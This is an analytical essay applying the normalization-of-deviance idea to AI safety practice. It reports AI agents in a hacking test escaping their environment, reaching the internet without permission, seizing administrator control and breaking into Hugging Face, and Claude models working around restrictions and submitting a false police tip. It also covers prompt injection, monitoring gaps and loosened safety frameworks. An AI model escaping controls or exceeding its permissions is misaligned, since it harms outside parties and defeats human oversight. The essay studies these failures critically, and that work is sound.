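Most of the safety margin disappears early, while the office still seems well staffed. The office loses 100 days of margin when its capacity falls from 900 to 800 claims a day, but only about eight more when it falls from 400 to 200. Each later round of retirements seems to do less harm than the one before, so a manager who compares this year's result with last year's could conclude the problem is under control.

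Even an office with a written minimum of 80 days could relax it. If a yearly drill gives 70 days, managers might accept this because last year's figure was 73. They might redefine "running" to mean deciding only urgent claims. They could also buy a second AI system and count it as the backup instead of the clerks. That would help if only the first system broke down, but not if both depended on the same data centre or misread the rules in the same way.

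### Two warnings from inside the field

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in an essay that the software developer Simon Willison recommended and quoted on his blog (Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). Rehberger was especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI system reads. He argued that vendors treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models don't consistently follow instructions. He conceded that this usually goes well, but argued that over time companies relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He wrote that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious economic harm.

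Rehberger's argument draws on how companies build and sell their products. Anthropic's figures on bypassed permissions support part of it, since they show users becoming less cautious. But the figures don't show whether this happened because nothing had gone wrong or because users found the prompts annoying.

Defences have also improved since he wrote. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in 2026, none of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the automated check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a similar check in the company's own coding tool, 5.8% of attempts succeeded. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If the repeats add little new information, the 95% upper bound on Claude's failure rate is about 4%, not the 0.4% that 720 independent trials would support. The attacks had also been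 tuned against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would adapt them to a newer one.

Barkett and colleagues make a broader case about the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Besides *Challenger* and the 737 MAX, they discuss the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Its operators had got used to dealing with minor faults through informal workarounds, and then faced a combination of faults that their training had not covered. From these accidents they draw four mechanisms, and they think AI companies show all of them:

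- Production pressure comes from competition between companies and from rivalry between the United States and China.
- False assurance comes from treating good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps the concerns of safety researchers from affecting decisions about products. Their main evidence is that several researchers left and publicly criticized their employers' priorities.
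- Weak independent oversight results from companies writing, testing and enforcing their own safety policies.

This makes drift plausible, but the paper doesn't trace any one limit through a series of decisions, as Vaughan did with the O-rings. It asserts that the burden of proof in AI development has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA, yet it cites no release decision documented as closely as the teleconference before *Challenger*'s launch.

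Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They accept that their evidence fits normalization but also fits companies learning under difficult conditions. Full records usually become available only after a disaster. They suggest checking whether companies revise their policies in response to new safety evidence or to competitors' actions, which would at least help distinguish learning from normalization. They also admit that they treat companies and governments as too similar.

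### How well the Shuttle comparison fits

Any scorch mark on an O-ring was a departure from NASA's design, but AI developers have no comparable agreed design standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most existing standards for managing AI risk were meant for narrower systems, and that fast technical change has left researchers without a stable consensus.

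This weakens the comparison, because it becomes too easy to call any decision one dislikes "drift". The idea still applies where a company has published commitments, since those count as standards in Vaughan's sense. Where there is no commitment, Barkett and colleagues argue that common practice becomes the standard. A bad practice would then never count as deviant.

Frequent new models give companies more chances to fix problems. Anthropic cut sandbox breaches from 39% to 3.1% between versions, whereas NASA flew essentially the same joint for years without fixing it. But a new model is a new system, so its predecessor's clean record is weaker evidence about how it will behave. A company that relies on that record anyway is making a weaker argument than NASA made about the O-rings.

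People in AI also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did. Some companies employ large safety teams and publish research on their own failures, and Anthropic measured how carelessly its customers approve permission requests. This openness should make drift easier to catch, but it may not be enough to stop it, since NASA lost *Columbia* seven years after Vaughan's book on *Challenger* was published.

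For everyday tasks, AI companies have much better evidence than NASA had from its 24 flights, because they can observe millions of sessions and run experiments with a thousand people. Most mistakes are also recoverable. In a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. These are good conditions for recalibrating limits on routine work such as code edits. They don't help much with rare and severe failures, because harmless code edits don't test what an agent would do with control of a power station.

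A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than it was for the Shuttle, because an AI model may act more carefully when it suspects a test, and attackers will look for whatever its developers have overlooked. The Shuttle's O-rings behaved the same whether or not engineers were watching, and nobody was trying to make them fail.

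## How warning signs from AI agents were judged in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents breaking the rules of their environment at least twice in the previous two months, and the work continued both times.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to learn what a model can do at full strength. But it still meant agents to work alone in most of its training and test environments, and in many it gave them no internet access.

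The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Whom the news reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The work continued | Not the leaders who handled the July outage |
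| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Responders, but the July leaders did not know about the message board |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | They closed the gaps they knew of and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | The leaders of incident response |
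| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving internal accounts | They stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day | The company's executives |

Agents had won administrator control of the shared service the day before the June alert. They broke into Hugging Face two weeks after it.

### The standard behind each decision

OpenAI has not said which team noticed the agents in May or how it judged them. The agents had clearly broken a rule by reaching the internet where OpenAI did not allow it, but the rules for how staff should respond seem to have been much less clear. In August OpenAI was still defining which misbehaviour employees had to escalate and deciding who could pause a run or approve restarting it. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that some experts thought OpenAI might have crossed limits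 it had set for itself. Such company-wide limits are not much help to an on-call engineer who has to judge a single alert.

The decision to let the test continue on that Saturday, 27 June, is the most revealing of the four because the people who made it largely understood what was happening. Responders had worked out that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for leaving out its employees' reasoning, so we can only guess why they let the test continue.

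OpenAI's staff may have worried less about the alert once they traced it to a hacking test. A stranger scanning the company's network would be an emergency, but people expect a hacking test to produce hacking. NASA's managers similarly paid less attention to foam loss once they could call it "in-family." But the agents were supposed to attack the target in their task, and they were instead attacking a service that OpenAI ran for its own research.

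A written scale might have produced a different answer. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) later applied its warning indicators, mentioned in the last section, to this incident and to others at Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a "concerning convergence of behaviors", including deception and acquiring resources without permission, though its analysts had the advantage of already knowing about the breach.

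On 5 July OpenAI treated the problem as a break-in through a software flaw. By that standard, the problem was over once staff had revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew of. Within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again by a different route, and they soon had a new message board. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that closing a particular hole is no longer enough, because an AI system may find another way back to the same behaviour. Leaders who knew about the earlier message board might have asked whether the agents had learned to look for one, since some had trained while it existed.

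When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, OpenAI did not recognize the work of its own agents. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

The June and July alerts both led back to ExploitGym, but staff stopped the test only in July. By then the agents were taking over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, which is probably why staff stopped it. If so, in practice staff stopped a test only when agents went far beyond the written limits on their actions.

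No outside body was in a good position to step in earlier. Küsters points out that the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell the AI Office about any of this.

OpenAI wrote in its public statement that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could". The LessWrong commentary noticed the difference. By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that somebody fell short of a standard, not just that another response was possible.

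### Normalization, poor communication or weak security

The LessWrong commentary comes closest to describing normalization of deviance. It argues that OpenAI's teams repeatedly learned that the models were communicating, and that "no one thought it was a big deal". It also argues that OpenAI expected models to keep trying to get past their controls, so one more attempt did not stand out.

OpenAI's account gives this some support. The company describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend, as a constant problem that it mostly manages to patch. Agents looking for answers online could easily have seemed like another case of it. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the breach. But it measured this increase afterwards, so the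 figures can't establish that anyone saw it at the time and got used to it.

Two bad decisions also don't amount to normalization unless the first made the second easier. When Marshall's managers accepted gas leaking past the O-rings in February 1985, they cited an earlier review on their chart as justification. OpenAI has released no comparable record of one decision relying on an earlier one. If the responders in June had never heard about the observation in May, two groups made similar misjudgments a month apart without any change in the acceptance criteria.

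A failure of detection and communication explains the restart on 7 July better. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days before the outage investigation began. This would fit Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy, in which information can fail to reach decision-makers without anyone hiding it. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

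Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also emphasizes inadequate monitoring. Küsters, drawing on a 5 August conference talk by two OpenAI employees, wrote that the behaviour came to light only through the outage. OpenAI's fuller report three weeks later showed that people had seen it twice before the outage. On 27 June the alarm went off, responders traced it to the right test, and the test continued. A better alarm would not have changed that decision, although knowing more clearly how far the agents had got might have.

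Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, regard the breach as primarily a security problem. They think OpenAI could have prevented it with known methods for controlling agents, though they expect more capable agents to need better ones. On this view, the breach can be explained without a theory of shifting standards, because a company can't drift away from methods it never used.

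Weak security explains how the agents could get out, but not why a wealthy company with specialist safety staff had not taken known precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan blame a "move fast and break things" attitude and call for standards on how AI companies organize themselves. Their argument is close to Vaughan's point about production pressure. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

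FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents in complex systems where several small failures combine in a way nobody could reasonably foresee. OpenAI's report similarly attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The early signals count against this explanation, because staff had already seen agents communicate and reach the internet, the two behaviours that made the breach possible.

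Poor communication seems to best explain why OpenAI restarted the tests in July, and weak security seems to best explain why the agents could escape. The June decision is the most likely example of normalization of deviance, but it could also have been a simple misreading of an alert.

### Warnings about the pace of testing

Months before the breach, two employees emailed OpenAI executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

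This warning reached people with the power to slow the tests, and it identified a weakness that mattered in July. The Times had seen the messages, so the evidence for the exchange is stronger than recollection, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on two unnamed employees. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them, but needs to improve faster. Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions.

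Release dates can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. They may have mattered indirectly, by setting the pace for all testing and leaving little time to extend monitoring to internal work. A safety employee who resigned in the autumn blamed the company's fast-paced culture more generally (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026).

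At NASA, some engineers kept quiet because they did not want to go over their superiors' heads. At OpenAI, some evidence against that explanation comes from the company's critics. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until OpenAI fired the three of them around the start of October. They worked on safety research, so an on-call security engineer's experience may have been different. They say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

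### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

A record of what the on-call staff wrote or said on 27 June would be the most useful document. If they argued that agents had done this before without causing harm, that would be strong evidence of normalization. If they thought a hacking test was bound to set off such an alarm, they had misjudged what the alert meant. They may have believed they had no authority to stop the run, in which case the fault lay in OpenAI's rules.

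OpenAI could also go through every alert since January that staff had traced to a training run or a test. Reviewers who did not know what happened next would grade each alert by severity. If standards had drifted, staff would have stopped fewer runs over time for alerts of the same severity and cited earlier cases more often in their notes. If communication was the problem, the response would have depended on which team received the alert, with no trend over time. If weak security was the only problem, neither pattern should appear.

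The outside investigation couldn't answer these questions. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May observation and the June alert. The two groups received about 1,300 agent transcripts, which are good evidence of how the agents reasoned but not of how employees did. METR has since argued that independent investigators need to be able to interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

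State prosecutors may get OpenAI's internal records first. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Such records could considerably change the account of what happened, as NASA's archive did for Vaughan.

### Limits that held or became stricter

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorized tasks.

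In this case, OpenAI gave up a release date when a result missed its standard. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had come to accept any misbehaviour that did no visible harm. The decision may have delayed it by only weeks, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but that is still longer than the delay of hours that NASA refused the *Challenger* engineers.

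The decision came two months after the breach, while prosecutors and the public were watching, so we can't infer much from it about how OpenAI would have acted in June. It also concerned a different limit. Even before July, OpenAI put stronger safeguards on the models it offered to customers than on those it was testing internally. An organization can enforce one limit while relaxing another, as NASA did in 2002 when it grounded the Shuttles for other faults but not for foam.

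OpenAI tightened its internal limits after the breach. It paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The alert of 27 June was true, so under this rule responders should have paused the test if OpenAI classed the alert among the most severe.

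In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

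An organization that had normalized deviance would have treated the minimal impact as a reason to carry on. But Anthropic had at least one earlier warning. Axios reported in August that both Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

Anthropic was also slow to notice at least one of the October cases. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Cutting off internet access is a sensible response to that delay, because it protects outsiders even when nobody at the company notices a problem. But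 Anthropic has only suspended access, so the protection will end when it decides that its tests need the internet again.

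## Whether AI companies' safety thresholds have weakened

Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company's staff handled a particular alert, but they can compare successive versions of its published safety framework. Barkett and colleagues propose using these revisions to tell learning from normalization of deviance. They expect a company that is learning to revise its policy in response to new safety information, and to qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is normalizing deviance, they expect its revisions to respond to competitive events, its language to become more permissive, and its allowances for what competitors do to become more entrenched.

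They call this only a partial test. Competitors release models so often that a revision can follow a release by coincidence. If rivals release important models at random, once a month on average, about 63% of revisions will come within 30 days after a release by chance. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, so about five of those revisions would look like responses to a competitor even if none was. An organization may also loosen a limit because it has learned something, as when a road authority tests its steel and finds that longer cracks are safe. The timing and direction of a revision are therefore not enough to show why a company made it. We also have to look at the reasons the company gave, though it may have had others.

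### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes it as the first framework of its kind. The policy matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

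In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its safety policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish a required safety buffer, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold scale-up before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates.

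This looks a little like the O-ring history, in which NASA departed from a rule, saw no harm and relaxed the rule. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the buffer reliably. Those are good reasons to think the old rules were unworkable, but they aren't evidence that a smaller margin is safe.

Version 2.0 was stricter in other ways. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research, and required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

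Anthropic also widened an escape clause in 2024. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy had let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Barkett and colleagues expect normalization to produce this kind of change.

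In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the range of people that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", whereas the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question depended mostly on large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

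The test works poorly in this case because Anthropic cited neither a new safety finding nor a competitor. It may have noticed, as the deadline approached, that the standard was stricter than the hazard required. It may also have been making the standard easier to meet.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had mitigated them.

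Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the threshold and the requirement. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic continued this kind of analysis. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement.

Anthropic also dropped the pause commitment. It changed stronger security against theft by states (Security Level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale) from something it would do alone to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering its public models and some it used only internally.

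Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- Governments had been slow to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that Security Level 5 was "currently not possible".

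The first reason is information about safety, so it is consistent with Anthropic changing its standards because it learned something. But uncertainty about whether a limit has been crossed could equally justify more caution, and Anthropic says it applied safeguards early in such cases. The RAND quotation supports less than it seems to, because the standard Anthropic had moved into its recommendations was Level 4.

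The main argument for dropping the pause was that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competition it expected rather than to a particular rival's release.

That puts the change on the normalization side of the test, but it does not fit Vaughan's concept very well. NASA's managers came to believe that a damaged joint was safe enough to fly, whereas Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if it goes ahead because other companies' models are also dangerous. Going ahead on those terms would be a deliberate trade-off. Some people may find this more objectionable than drift, but it requires a remedy other than pointing out the risk, which Anthropic would already have acknowledged.

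### Do strict thresholds discourage honesty?

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

NASA's managers similarly kept a strict rule on paper but avoided applying it by not calling the foam loss on STS-112 an anomaly.

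However, the argument counts against any threshold with burdensome consequences, and a threshold without consequences isn't much of a safeguard. The incentive also depends on letting the company that bears the burden decide whether it has crossed the threshold, so giving that decision to someone else would be another way to weaken it.

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the rewrite. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because under the commitment such a release would have done more damage to its reputation. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reporting. Anthropic would also judge its own progress and decide what to redact.

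They became more positive partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, retaining a promise that the company would not honour was worse than withdrawing it openly. If Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They still thought the company could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

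Some evidence suggests that the new goals affect what Anthropic does. It launched its planned security research projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early, in October 2026. Meeting its own goals is encouraging, but it is little evidence of whether those goals are enough.

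### The threshold for automated AI research

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the higher of the two old thresholds for AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The company has since revised this definition twice.

In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy clarified that meeting the threshold required AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast. Doubling researchers' productivity would not count. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which more computing power and better algorithms normally increase "effective scale" ninefold each year. Doubling that rate of progress would mean an 81-fold increase in one year, equal to two normal years of progress.

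Version 3.4, from July, excluded another case, in which progress would have slowed to half its former rate because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools restored it to the old rate. AI would then account for half of all progress, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace might simply continue.

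Both clarifications ruled out interpretations under which Anthropic could have crossed the threshold sooner. They make sense if the danger is a sudden acceleration, but they don't fully cover a gradual loss of human control. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A company could therefore delegate nearly all its research without meeting either criterion, as long as it still needed a few people and progress had not doubled. That company would have reached the AI R&D-4 threshold much earlier.

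Some of the other changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated explicitly that it could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, saying that the revision better matched the threat. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a public report, but also let it show the full text to as few as 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

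### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

Outside reviewers have found problems in how Anthropic applied the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, and thought the evidence inadequate. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since.

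In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

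In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. The public report had thus understated the acceleration at the point where a small difference mattered most.

METR published a broader assessment on the same day. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. One analysis, based on an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

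An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't prove whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two, so the answer depends on where the burden of proof lies. Since 2024, Anthropic had been required to show that its models were far enough from the thresholds. Under version 3.4, it considers this threshold met if it determines that one of the conditions holds. In wording at least, the default has moved from treating a threshold as crossed unless shown otherwise towards treating it as not crossed until Anthropic decides it is.

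Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still think capability had jumped just once. The data on unreleased models make the case for a lasting acceleration more convincing.

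In early November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's public findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. These statements are compatible because the judgment about Mythos 5.2 covered only that model, while the amended prospectus considered where the company's research was heading.

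The declaration gives some support to the incentive argument, since Anthropic admitted crossing a line when doing so no longer implied a pause. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to mislead investors. Either could have prompted the statement. The cautious wording in August also suggests that Anthropic still had some incentive to say "not yet" even without the pause.

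It is unclear how much the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Version 3.4 requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that itself crosses the threshold for automated research. On a literal reading, Anthropic can have met the threshold without having such a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still ask for a review, but according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

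### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one whose risk was still critical.

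In version 2, released in April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and added AI self-improvement. Under a new clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

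Like Anthropic's escape clause, this ties a safety requirement directly to what competitors do. The conditions would make any use of it a public waiver, but they don't prevent the overall risk from rising gradually. If companies accepted any change that added no more than 10% to the industry's existing risk, each change might seem minor, but eight successive increases of 10% would more than double the total risk.

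In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) found that version 2 of the framework calls for evaluations of only a small minority of AI risks and encourages the release of systems with "medium" capabilities for causing severe harm. It also lets the chief executive approve the release of more dangerous systems. They analyzed the text of only one version, so their findings can't show a trend or how OpenAI behaves. The company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it can be stricter in practice than the framework requires.

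OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026. The limits may not have changed much if other staff took over the work with the same authority. Otherwise, the framework could have become weaker even if its text stayed the same. The change to OpenAI's rules for internal alerts is easier to interpret, because the company tightened them after a safety failure, the Hugging Face breach.

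Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly broadened its safety framework. It covered models that might resist their operators and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. These changes fit learning better than normalization of deviance, although covering more risks doesn't necessarily mean setting stricter limits on each one.

### Which revisions fit which explanation

In the table, "competition" means that a change fits what Barkett and colleagues expect from normalization, not that the company had stopped noticing the risk.

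| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Direction | Stated reason | Reading that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | Looser | Short intervals led to rushed tests | Learning about the tests, though after a missed deadline |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Restrictions could loosen in an extreme emergency | They could loosen if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards | Looser | None in the changelog | Competition |
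| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excluded a few kinds of insider | It excluded more of them | Looser | Theft by insiders contributed little to the risk | Unclear, possibly an approaching deadline |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | No general commitment to pause | Looser | Pausing alone could let less careful developers lead | Competition |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Affirmative case once AI can do an entry-level researcher's work | A "strong argument", recommended to the industry at a higher threshold | Looser | Ambiguous tests, and limits on what one company can do | Mixed |
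| Anthropic, February 2026 | Security against theft by states at higher capability levels | The same security as an industry-wide recommendation | Looser | Too hard to achieve alone | Competition and cost |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | ASL-3 protections | Kept | Unchanged | They had proved feasible | Learning |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports, covering some internal models | Stricter | An earlier report had proved useful | Learning |
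| Anthropic, April and July 2026 | A research threshold open to several readings | Readings that were easier to meet ruled out | Looser | To match what the threshold was meant to detect | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No clause on competitors' releases | Requirements may change after a competitor's release | Looser | The risks may have changed | Competition |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold added | Stricter | New research on the risk | Learning |

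Anthropic's commitments about future actions have weakened, while its reporting has improved and its existing safeguards have mostly stayed in place. The clearest match with normalization of deviance is the growing role of competition, which was grounds for an emergency exception in 2023 and became a main reason for the structure of the 2026 policy. Competition can also strengthen safeguards, since Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost no more.

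### Open changes and unnoticed ones

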